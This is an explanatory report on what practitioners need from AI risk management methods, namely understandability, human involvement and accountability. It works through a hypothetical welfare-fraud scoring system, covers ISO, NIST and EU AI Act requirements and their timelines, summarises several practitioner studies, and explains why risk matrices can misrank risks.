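# Understandability, human involvement and accountability as requirements for AI risk management methods

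## Risk management methods and the people who use them

A risk management method is a repeatable procedure for identifying, rating, reducing and monitoring the possible harms of an AI system. Organisations took the idea from older fields such as medical devices and industrial safety, and now apply it to software that screens job applicants, reads X-rays or picks tax returns for audit. Each round produces documents that people with very different training have to act on, for example by approving a launch, changing a model, contesting a decision or opening an inquiry.

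Practitioners at workshops in Munich asked that AI risk management methods be understandable to experts and non-experts, keep people involved and make clear who is accountable. These are requirements from the people who use the methods, not legal duties that a regulator can enforce. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management for general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks, was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes risk management compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but that duty does not apply yet.

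### One system through the cycle

Suppose a city's welfare agency receives 40,000 applications for housing support a year and has the staff to investigate 2,000 of them for error or fraud. It buys software that scores every application, and its investigators work down from the highest score. The agency suspends payment during each investigation, which takes five weeks on average. The company that sells the software is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The applicants are affected persons, because the software helps decide about them, although they don't use it themselves.

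The cycle starts with identifying risks. The team writes down what could go wrong, for whom and how. For example, the software may have learned from old fraud cases that irregular income is a warning sign. People with several short jobs would then rise in the ranking whether or not they had misreported anything, lose five weeks of support and fall behind with the rent. Investigators might also start to treat a high score as proof, or somebody in the agency might use the scores to decide whose application to process first, which the provider never intended but could have foreseen. This step produces a risk register, a list with one row for each risk and, usually, the name of the person who has to deal with it.

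During analysis, the team estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose that in a trial year, 1,400 of the 2,000 investigations find nothing wrong. People with several jobs make up 4,000 of the 40,000 applicants and are the subject of 420 of those 1,400 investigations. That is 10.5% of the group, compared with 2.7% of everyone else (980 out of 36,000), or nearly four times the rate. The team then turns the finding into a rating, often a cell in a risk matrix, which is a grid that combines a likelihood band with a severity band. The cell doesn't show which group was used as the denominator, although that choice can change the rating. The 420 people are about 1% of all applicants, which many matrices would label "unlikely", but about one in ten of the applicants with several jobs.

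To evaluate the risk, the team compares the rating with a limit it set beforehand. Suppose the limit is that no group's rate of fruitless investigations may exceed 1.5 times the rate for everyone else. The trial result far exceeds this limit, so the team lists the risk for treatment. The organisation chose this limit itself. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify an acceptable level, so organisations would still choose their own.

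*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to treat a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Avoiding the risk would mean leaving the software switched off. Transferring it, through insurance or a clause in the purchase contract, would move the cost of a lawsuit to someone else, but the applicant would still go five weeks without support. The agency and the provider choose mitigation, and their plan sets out who does what by when. The provider removes the measure of income variation and retrains the model, and the agency keeps paying during investigations.

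In a second trial, investigations find nothing for 200 of the 4,000 people with several jobs (5%) and 1,200 of the other 36,000 (3.3%), which just meets the limit. But 1,400 households a year still go through a fruitless investigation. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after the measures to reduce it. The applicants bear this risk, but only an executive signs the statement accepting it.

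Each quarter after launch, the agency updates a monitoring record with the two rates, the complaints and the cases in which investigators departed from the ranking. If a delivery company opens in the city and the number of people with irregular work doubles, the ratio may rise above 1.5 again, in which case the team has to go back to the register.

### Who has to act on the results

Six kinds of people need something from these documents, and they need it for different decisions.

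| Role | Works mainly from | Has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at the provider | Risk register and the test results behind each rating | What to change in the data or the model, and whether the change worked |
| Compliance officer | The complete set of records | Whether every risk has an owner, evidence and a treatment, and whether the records meet the law |
| Executive | Ratings, mitigation plan, statement of residual risk | Whether to launch, wait or stop, and whether to accept what remains |
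| Frontline official | Known weaknesses of the system, instructions, monitoring record | Whether to follow the ranking in the case at hand, and when to report a fault |
| Affected person | A plain account of what the system does and how to complain | Whether to ask for reasons, contest the outcome or seek help |
| Regulator | Risk records and monitoring record | Whether provider and deployer met their duties, and what to order if they did not |

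All six people need to be able to use the same finding. The developer needs the 10.5% and the 2.7%, and the data behind them. An executive with thirty such findings needs to know which three to worry about. The percentages are of little use to an applicant, who needs to know that a history of short jobs may have moved her file up the list, that her payments will continue, and whom to call.

The people who use risk management methods do not divide neatly into experts and laypeople. A non-expert here is someone without training in AI or in risk analysis, and a specialist in one can be a non-expert in the other. An investigator who has read housing applications for twenty years may know far better than a data scientist why a cleaner has four employers.

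Since July 2026, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level, so the people who read a system's documentation may not be prepared for it. Under the same amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain this documentation "in accessible language" through the regulator that supervises the market, but applicants cannot invoke that right themselves.

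Job titles also don't specify who holds which responsibility for a risk. The EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose models divides the work into four parts. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code does not bind a welfare agency or its software supplier, but they could easily use the same division. A product manager could own the irregular-income risk, the compliance officer could support and monitor, the board could oversee, and an internal auditor could check the other three.

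### The frameworks that recur

Most AI risk management methods borrow their steps from ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guideline on risk management, whose current edition dates from 2018. An organisation that follows it first sets the scope, context and criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates, treats and monitors risks, consulting people and keeping records throughout. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) apply the consultation step to AI and ask for early and continuous contact with developers, end users, regulators and specialists in the relevant field.

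ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's objectives. A welfare agency could therefore follow it and record the irregular-income problem as a risk of lawsuits and bad press. The draft European standard instead covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and treats risk in terms of the probability and severity of that harm. CEN-CENELEC says it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The two approaches can rank the same risks differently, because harm to people who rarely sue may cost the agency almost nothing.

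The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions. As Barrett and colleagues summarise them, Govern covers policies, roles and responsibilities; Map covers identifying risks in context; Measure covers rating how trustworthy the system is; and Manage covers decisions to prioritise, avoid, mitigate or accept risks. In the welfare case, naming the executive who will sign belongs to Govern. Map includes the register and the limit of one and a half, since an organisation sets its risk tolerance there. Somewhat confusingly, Map also includes estimating each harm's likelihood and magnitude, for which feedback from people outside the development team is one of the listed sources. Measure includes the trial comparisons and some way of tracking risks that nobody can yet measure.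 Manage includes the decision whether to go ahead, the mitigation plan and the means of switching the system off.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, specifies a management system for AI. Unlike ISO 31000, which offers guidance, it sets requirements that an outside auditor can certify an organisation against. The auditor looks for an AI policy, assigned roles, competent staff, internal audits and management reviews, along with procedures for assessing risks and effects on individuals and society. A certificate is evidence that the provider has these procedures and follows them, but only weak evidence that this particular ranking treats people with four employers fairly.

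Article 9 of the AI Act makes much of the risk management cycle a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider must set up, document and maintain a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also add any risks found by monitoring the system after the sale, and take measures until it can judge the residual risk acceptable.

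The welfare software very probably counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act's exemption for minor preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile individuals, even if the provider argues that its software only sorts a queue. If the software is high-risk, the Article 9 duty would fall on the company. The agency, as a public deployer, must also carry out an impact assessment, a structured and documented examination of how its use of the system may affect people's fundamental rights.

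### Where the European rules stand in December 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

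A high-risk system put into service before the duties start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the welfare agency starts using its software in March 2027 and does not change the design, the provider can go more than three years without an Article 9 duty. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

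The missing standards matter because Article 9 is short and general. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider that follows it meets the corresponding part of the law (a "presumption of conformity"). The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025.

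By late October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, was the only standard supporting the EU AI Act that had taken legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a way to show conformity with Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October.

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft and may change. *AI Risk Management* (2026) records that DIN, Germany's standards institute, took public comments on it from 11 September to 11 November 2026. A provider can now use a harmonised standard to show that it manages quality, but there is none yet for Article 9. Standard Intelligence (2026), a vendor in this market, recommends using ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, in the interim. This is sensible preparation, but neither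 standard gives a provider the presumption of conformity.

Outsiders have had trouble following how these standards are drafted. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman reported a request for the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complaint matters to anyone who wants affected persons to have a say, because the standard will shape what thousands of providers count as an adequate assessment.

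### Two meanings of human involvement

When practitioners ask that a method keep people involved, they can mean participation or human oversight. Participation means that people outside the development team, especially those the system affects, help assess the risks. Human oversight means that a person monitors the running system and can correct, override or stop it, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. In the welfare case, the agency might invite participation by consulting tenants' groups about the risks before it signs the contract. An investigator exercises oversight when she reviews a file and decides that the score makes no sense.

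Kandikatla and Radeljić describe three forms of human oversight. A human in the loop checks outputs as the system produces them, a human on the loop watches a largely independent system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human in command keeps final authority over the system. For example, an investigator who must confirm every case before it opens is in the loop, a supervisor who checks a weekly dashboard is on the loop, and a director who can cancel the software is in command.

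The same paper shows how easily participation and oversight can be confused. It describes the early consultation of stakeholders as "embedding human oversight at this stage", but its list of people to consult does not expressly include the people a system makes decisions about. This may do little harm where the user is also the person at risk. But a welfare applicant is not the user, and an agency could consult everyone on the list without meeting any applicants.

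Neither activity can replace the other. The investigator sees one file at a time, so cannot tell that people with several jobs face fruitless investigations at nearly four times the usual rate. Tenants' groups could well have predicted that pattern, because their members live with irregular pay, but they will not be there when the software misreads a particular payslip.

The evidence that each works also differs. For participation, it would include what the participants raised and whether the risk register, the limits or the mitigation plan changed as a result. An attendance list proves very little. Better evidence would come from comparing assessments made with and without participants to see which found more of the harms that later occurred.

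To assess oversight, one has to know whether people catch the system's mistakes. If investigators depart from the software's ranking in 3% of cases, the software may be nearly always right, or the investigators may have stopped checking. Finding out which requires testing investigators on cases with known correct answers, including some that the software gets wrong, and counting how often they notice the errors.

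## What practitioners said they need

The three requirements come from two workshops that Hohma, Boch and two colleagues at the Technical University of Munich held for people who work with AI (*Investigating accountability for Artificial Intelligence through risk governance*, 2023). The researchers wanted to know how organisations could use ordinary risk management to settle who is accountable for an AI system, and why so few practitioners used the existing methods.

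### The Munich workshops

Eighteen people, including three organisers, attended the first workshop. Eight worked in academia and ten in the private sector, with backgrounds in engineering, data science, ethics, law, policy and sustainability. The organisers found participants through professional social media and their own contacts, and the group met online.

Participants began with an open discussion of the most pressing challenges in AI risk and accountability. The organisers' notes list eight topics: trust, biased data, education, explainability, privacy, regulation, safety, and whether people should build a system just because they can. On explainability, participants saw a gap between what developers can explain about a system and what people need explained. They added that an explanation only helps if its audience can follow it. On safety, they said that no technology is completely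 safe and asked how to decide how much risk is bearable.

The participants then split into groups to work on three case studies: how an autonomous car should adjust its driving style, whether robots should support elderly people, and how an algorithm should rate creditworthiness. Each group listed risks on a shared online board, proposed ways to manage some of them, and named who should act. They did not have time to discuss every risk.

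Most of the risks practitioners listed concerned society, end users or the organisations involved, and few concerned the system's accuracy, robustness or security. Hohma and colleagues suspect that the workshop's connection with AI ethics led participants to focus on harms to users. The proposed measures ranged from extensive testing to debates with affected people, clearer manuals and more diverse teams. The groups held the provider responsible for nearly every risk and named regulators second most often, but they did not discuss which person or department at the provider should do the work.

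The second workshop addressed that question. Nineteen people attended, again including three organisers, and the other 16 worked in industry. Some of them had also attended the first workshop, so the two workshops had fewer than 31 different participants in total.

The organisers presented the EU's draft AI Act and ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, then ran a poll. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they noticed AI risks in their everyday work, one said no and two did not vote. Only two said they used any method or technical tool to handle those risks. Eleven said they used none, and three did not vote.

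Participants then typed short answers to four open questions, and the organisers displayed the answers as word clouds. When asked what works in current risk management, participants named the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), tools for detecting bias, and awareness of the risks. When asked what doesn't work, they pointed above all to accountability, which they said current tools don't clearly define or distribute. They also said that public opinion and feedback from different stakeholders were missing, and that the tools were unclear and handled unforeseen events poorly. Their everyday problems included "no process to follow", "no remediation plan", a lack of expertise, and models whose workings nobody could inspect.

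The fourth question was what participants would require of a good tool. Hohma and colleagues summarise several of the answers ("non-expert and expert", "easy for all to use", "clarity", "transparency", "explainability") as a need for the tool to be understandable by everyone. They grouped "human involvement" and "accountability" as another key characteristic. Participants also wanted clear definitions of the risks, scenarios that show how to reduce them, failsafes, room to adapt and extend the tool, and a long-term view. In the discussion, participants rejected a single method for every case and preferred a generic core with add-ons for particular contexts.

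Finally, two groups designed their own risk management processes on a canvas, a form with space for each step, its activities and the people responsible. One group chose to address unfairness towards particular groups of people, and the other unanticipated effects on humans. Each designed one process to prevent the harm and another to respond after it happened. All four processes had roughly the same steps: analyse the problem, plan a response, carry it out and test the outcome.

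In the preventive designs, managers mostly set the goals and strategy, and developers carried out and tested the measures. In the designs for responding to harm, all the teams shared responsibility at every step. This may be realistic in an emergency, but it would make it hard to establish afterwards who should have acted.

### Five characteristics and six calls for action

Hohma and colleagues derived five characteristics that a risk management method should have. Balance means it has a standard foundation but still fits an organisation's situation. Extendability means users can add new risks, technologies and rules. Representation means it covers risks completely, including effects on people, with input from different stakeholders. Transparency means experts and non-experts can understand and use it. Long-term orientation means users keep monitoring and updating their assessment.

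They also addressed six calls for action to regulators and organisations:

- define the risks clearly
- standardise risk governance
- provide clear accountability frameworks
- produce methods that are transparent, widely understandable and practical
- include evaluations of the impact on humans
- clarify how to handle unforeseen events

Understandability is in both lists, as transparency in one and as the fourth call in the other. Participants named human involvement and accountability when asked what they require, but neither is among the five characteristics.

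Hohma and colleagues cover part of human involvement under representation, where they suggest that feedback from experts or the wider population could make an assessment more complete. The fifth call, to evaluate the impact on humans, is related, but an analyst can do that without speaking to any of them. Neither list includes human oversight. It is unclear from two words in a word cloud whether the participants meant oversight, participation or both.

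Accountability became the third call for action. The explanation of transparency also mentions it as a benefit, because a method that people understand can help reveal who is responsible for what. It isn't a separate characteristic, probably because the researchers treated it as the purpose of risk management from the start. This leaves a gap in the list, since the welfare agency could buy a method with all five characteristics and still leave the column for the risk's owner empty.

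### How much weight the workshops can bear

The list of what practitioners need comes from a small sample of fewer than 31 volunteers. People who respond to an invitation about AI accountability probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. The researchers worked from notes rather than recordings, paraphrased what people said, and treated the most frequent topics as the most urgent, which favours topics that a few talkative participants keep raising. However, they kept every topic in the results, even if it came up only once, and they describe the work as exploratory.

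Another doubt is that the organisers' presentation before the poll in the second workshop could have prompted the answers. It covered the EU guidelines, which set out seven principles, including human agency and oversight, transparency, and accountability. Participants then typed "human involvement", "transparency" and "accountability", though they may have held these views for years.

The finding that only two of the 16 practitioners used a method should be interpreted cautiously too. It covers only their own work, and a colleague in another department may have been running a risk process they never saw. The AI Act was also still a proposal at the time, so companies had less reason to have such a process.

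The workshops show that some practitioners found these things lacking in the tools they knew. Checking whether the same needs exist elsewhere requires evidence from people whom other researchers recruited and questioned in other ways.

### A process to follow

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies, mostly large multinationals, in the summer of 2022. Unlike most of the Munich participants, all 30 already assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning in their jobs, but they still described a patchwork of methods and wanted clearer guidance. The researchers showed them two safety engineering techniques already used in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power.

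In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), a team lists everything a system has to do and how each function could fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on the severity of its effect, the likelihood of its cause and the difficulty of detecting the problem. It multiplies the three scores into a "risk priority number" and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

In the welfare example, the team might give the irregular-income problem 7 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 6 for detection, which multiply to 336. An overnight crash that everyone notices in the morning might get 3, 4 and 1, which multiply to 12. A high detection score has to mean the failure is hard to detect, because otherwise the problems that are easiest to spot would rank higher. Rismani and colleagues describe this scale the other way round, which is probably a mistake.

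In System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a team examines how the parts of a system control one another. The team first asks what the people involved could lose. It then draws a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back. For each instruction, it asks what would happen if the instruction were missing, wrong or badly timed, and how that could happen.

STPA can find harms that occur when nothing has broken. The welfare software could rank the files as designed and the investigator could follow every rule, but a family would still lose five weeks of support if the agency learned too late that the family had done nothing wrong. To find this harm with FMEA, somebody would first have to think of it as a failure of a particular function.

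The practitioners agreed that both FMEA and STPA would give their work a useful structure. Several noticed, however, that FMEA doesn't prompt analysts to think about how people interact with the system. They also wanted to know whose harm to score, since the effects on the company, its users and society can differ greatly. One researcher said the scores were a problem because nobody could tell whether some risks were 10% or 90% likely. Many liked that STPA begins with the people who could lose something, but an ethicist warned that arrows and feedback loops represent social relations poorly. Participants doubted that either technique would work well for systems without a defined use, such as large language models.

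The practitioners also doubted that their companies were ready. A product manager thought the techniques were so far from engineering culture that companies would have to hire a new type of person to use them. Another manager wanted the processes to be simple enough for a diverse group to take part.

These responses are first impressions. The interviewer explained each technique in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical procedure for STPA, and then discussed it with participants for ten. Participants talked through how they might apply the steps, but nobody completed an analysis. Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people for an earlier study, were more sceptical and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning systems.

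### Understandable documents, models and results

In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) at Nokia Bell Labs tried to design a report template that people in different jobs could use. They began by working through the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 with two compliance experts. They then improved the template in half-hour sessions with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. After each batch of sessions they fixed the problems people had found, and they stopped at the fifth version, when no important new ones were emerging.

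This process produced four requirements. Two came from the literature and the initial interviews. A report should be complete, containing the minimum information the three frameworks require, and broad, covering all the system's components and its wider effects. The later sessions added two more. The template should be adaptable to different uses and to different roles, so that people with different levels of expertise can work with it.

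In the sessions, practitioners found it hard to imagine realistic risks under the frameworks' headings, such as individuals, groups and societies. The team therefore sorted the risks in the template by whether they come from the system's technical capabilities, from people's interaction with it, or from its effects on society, the economy and the environment.

To test the final version of the template, the researchers filled it in for an AI meeting assistant. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared the result with a generic report that had much the same content. They rated the new report as more complete and broader, but rated both highly for clear headings, ease of use and suitability for different roles. The test therefore provides no evidence that people in different jobs find the new template easier to understand than an ordinary one.

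The testers were also unlikely to find either report difficult, because they all worked with AI or its regulation and the researchers had sent them summaries of the three frameworks beforehand. Bogucka and colleagues describe them as new participants, but the eight practitioners have almost the same ages, specialisms and years of experience as the first eight people who helped design the template. If they are the same people, they rated a design they had helped to shape.

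A report can be readable without explaining the AI model it describes. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports discussions of the EU's seven principles for trustworthy AI with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whose jobs ranged from cyber security to marketing. Thirteen raised the explainability of AI models as a key challenge. Two said that senior leaders accepted a system's results more quickly when they could see how it worked. Another said that staff at their company had explanations of the models but did not share them with the platform's users.

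The Munich participants listed "explainability" and "easy for all to use" under the same question, so some may have wanted a model that is easier to understand and others a method that is easier to use. An executive can understand a plain account of the irregular-income risk without knowing how the software calculates a score, and a developer who understands the score can still struggle with the compliance forms.

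Other practitioners wanted to be able to check the work. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals and surveyed 44, including 29 of those consulted. They asked about tracking whether particular kinds of AI incident are becoming more frequent or more harmful, which is one part of risk management. Many of those consulted relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches.

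In the survey, 42 of the 44 respondents said they would use results on a dashboard if they could trust them. To trust them, they would need a transparent and reproducible method, clear rules about which incidents count, openness about reporting bias and missing data, and consistency over time. The general enthusiasm is weak evidence, because the researchers described their own project to the people they consulted before asking how useful it would be. The conditions for trust are more informative, because they show that "transparent" can mean that another analyst could repeat the calculation, which does little to help a reader who cannot follow it.

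### People in the assessment, and a name beside each risk

Several people whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed worried about who takes part in an assessment. One ethicist said that the team had diverse backgrounds but still imposed an American view on products used around the world. A product manager said this is hard to change because the people with the right expertise are usually outside the team, and finding them, explaining the project and helping them contribute takes time and money. Practitioners very much wanted to identify risks together with members of affected communities, but did so only when resources permitted.

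The professionals in Ireland and the UK talked more about human oversight. Eight of the 15 said AI systems did not have enough people in the loop, and eight wanted human checks at certain points. One compared these points to the thresholds at which a pilot has to take over from the automatic system. Two warned that the people doing the checks could bring in their own biases. Another argued that a reviewer who owns shares in the company cannot make an unbiased choice between profit and ethics.

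Ten of the 15 practitioners wanted clearer lines of responsibility. In some organisations, departments saw compliance documents as administrative work that another department should handle. People in non-technical jobs, such as marketing, tended to see accountability as the responsibility of outside suppliers or the compliance department, while technical staff focused on weaknesses in the system. In a company with both groups, each could reasonably believe the other was dealing with the problem.

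Rismani and colleagues heard similar concerns. A programme manager described teams that had to decide for themselves how fair a system needed to be, and asked, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" An ethics analyst said that the team assessing a component may have no power to act on what it finds. Product teams are rewarded for launching products. Making a named person responsible for each risk would not solve this unless that person could also delay a launch.

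The largest of these studies, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), treats participation, oversight and responsibility as separate requirements. It covers audits of whether an AI system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues derived 43 requirements from 74 academic papers, then asked 128 practitioners and researchers how much they agreed with each one.

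Practitioners said they need AI risk management methods that involve diverse stakeholders, including people whom a failure could harm. The methods should define when a person must review, override or approve a decision. They should also set out who investigates problems, who decides what to do and who approves continued use. Tools and documents should be understandable to their technical and non-technical audiences.

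Overall, 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. At least 75% of respondents agreed with 41 of the requirements and at least 60% with the other two, so all four of these had majority support. But sensible statements are easy to agree with, and respondents did not have to rank the requirements or say which they would give up to save money. Only 143 of the 1,720 people invited replied.

The written comments are more revealing because respondents could raise points the researchers had missed. Two respondents noted that the list neglected models, data and services from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement. Ten of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues had interviewed raised the same concern, saying they had to take other companies' compliance on faith.

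### What recurs, and who was not asked

| Study | People | Method | Main needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohma and colleagues | 18 and 19 attendees, including three organisers each time | Discussions, case studies, polls, design exercise | Understandability, human involvement, accountability, adaptability |
| Rismani and colleagues | 30 practitioners at six companies | Interviews, with first reactions to FMEA and STPA | Structure, attention to context, more perspectives, clear responsibility |
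| Bogucka and colleagues | 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts, then 13 testers | Repeated redesign of a template, then ratings | Completeness, breadth, adaptability to uses and roles |
| McCormack and colleagues | 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK | Structured interviews | Explainable models, human checks, clear responsibility, assessment tools |
| Mengesha and colleagues | 42 professionals consulted, 44 surveyed | Interviews, written answers, questionnaire | Reproducible results, clear definitions, open account of data gaps |
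| Owotogbe and colleagues | 128 practitioners and researchers | Ratings of requirements from the literature, with comments | Broad support for all 43 requirements, plus checks on suppliers |

All six studies include some form of understandability, although people used it to refer to the document, the model or the calculation. Accountability is prominent in four of the studies. The template by Bogucka and colleagues has a section for naming who is responsible, but accountability is not one of their four requirements. It is also not among the conditions for trusting incident data. The studies differ most on human involvement. Rismani and colleagues mainly heard about participation and McCormack and colleagues about oversight, while Owotogbe and colleagues cover both.

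Adaptability comes up at least as often as any of the three requirements from Munich (understandability, human involvement and accountability), so on frequency alone it would belong beside them. Munich participants wanted add-ons, and two of the Nokia team's four requirements concern adaptability. Practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues valued flexible definitions for new technologies, and almost half of those who spoke to McCormack and colleagues wanted criteria that vary with the use. Mengesha and colleagues let users define the incidents they want to track, because people in different sectors think about harm differently. Owotogbe and colleagues list adaptation to the domain and adaptation to the task as separate requirements.

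A few needs appear in only one study. Only participants in the consultations on incidents asked for an open account of reporting bias. Missing incident reports can make a growing problem look stable. Only the Nokia template gives benefits a section equal to the one on risks.

The agreement between the six studies is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The Munich organisers presented the EU's principles for trustworthy AI before their poll, and McCormack and colleagues built their interviews around the same principles. Bogucka and colleagues started from laws and standards, and Owotogbe and colleagues from published papers, many of which probably reported what practitioners had said. People who work in this field read many of the same documents, so they may repeat a requirement because it is familiar as well as because they have needed it in their work.

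None of the studies set out to recruit people who had been subject to an AI system's decisions. Mengesha and colleagues consulted seven people from civil society organisations and think tanks, who may speak for affected people but are not necessarily affected themselves. None of the studies reports including frontline officials who have to act on a system's scores, such as the investigators in the welfare example. Few small companies took part, although the Munich participants said such companies have particular trouble finding the resources to develop their own methods.

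The demand that non-experts understand a method comes largely from people who work with AI. They may be right about what others need, but a person whose payments have stopped might care more about reaching someone who can restart them than about a clear risk register. Bogucka and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem and recommend that future studies include people with different levels of knowledge about AI regulation and test how well the reports explain risks and benefits to everyone.

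## How experts and non-experts read risk ratings

An executive with thirty risks to consider will probably look at the ratings first, and many organisations produce those ratings with a risk matrix. A matrix can put risks in the wrong order, and people often misread it even when the order is right, though it looks easy to read.

### From bands to a score

Suppose a provider rates the possible harms of its system on a matrix with four bands for likelihood and four for severity. Each band covers values about ten times as large as the band below it.

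| Band | Likelihood | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under 10 |
| 2 | 0.1% to under 1% | 10 to 99 |
| 3 | 1% to under 10% | 100 to 999 |
| 4 | 10% or more | 1,000 or more |

The provider multiplies each risk's likelihood band number by its severity band number to get a score from 1 to 16, and deals with the highest scores first. Risk A has a 9% chance of harming 900 people, which puts it in band 3 for both, so it scores 9. Risk B has an 11% chance of harming 110 people, which puts it in band 4 for likelihood and band 3 for severity, so it scores 12 and comes first. But the expected harm, the likelihood multiplied by the number of people, is 81 people for A and about 12 for B, so the provider would start with the risk that has about one-seventh the expected harm.

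The bands cause this error. Likelihoods of 9% and 11% are nearly the same but fall in different bands, while harms to 110 and 900 people fall in the same band. The expected harm can be anywhere from 1 to 100 people for a risk in A's cell, and from 10 to 1,000 for a risk in B's cell. Where those ranges overlap, the score can't show which risk is larger.

Multiplying the band numbers adds another distortion. A 0.5% chance of harming 500 people and a 0.05% chance of harming 5,000 both have an expected harm of 2.5 people, but the first scores 6 (2 × 3) and the second 4 (1 × 4). Because each band is ten times the one below it, adding the numbers would make more sense, and both risks would then score 5. Adding would still rank B above A, 7 to 6. The risk priority number in FMEA, which also multiplies ranks, has similar problems.

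### When matrices get the order wrong

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that rating errors are a general weakness of risk matrices. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

One of Cox's examples, which also appears in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military safety standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible and a ten-pound spill as marginal or even critical. The small leak is therefore rated medium risk and the large one high. Over a week, however, the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds, more than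 five times as much as the large one.

Cox also argued that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards are rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his argument using a matrix that has only "low" and "high" on each axis. Hazards high on both axes rate high, those low on both rate low, and the rest rate medium.

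Suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, "high" starts at 0.5, and every hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 is rated medium, although its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both scales is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. In this example every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one, so a manager would do better to choose at random than to follow the ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlations between frequency and severity to be common, because risk management has already made many of the most severe hazards rare.

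Cox then worked out what a matrix would need to avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proof, sets out his three conditions for a matrix with green, yellow and red cells:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a risk whose likelihood and severity both rise must pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red.
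- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour, at least at the red and green extremes.

Weak consistency already rules out any matrix in which a red cell shares an edge with a green one. Lines of equal risk slope downwards across the matrix, because likelihood has to fall as severity rises for the expected harm to stay the same. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so a line of equal risk cuts across the shared edge, and some risks in the green cell are larger than some in the red cell.

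If a risk matrix meets all three conditions, its left column and bottom row must be entirely green, and the next column and row cannot contain any red. A three-by-three or four-by-four matrix with three colours has only one permissible pattern. Because the lowest likelihood band reaches down to zero, any harm in that band is green, even if it would be catastrophic. An organisation that worries about rare disasters may not want such a matrix.

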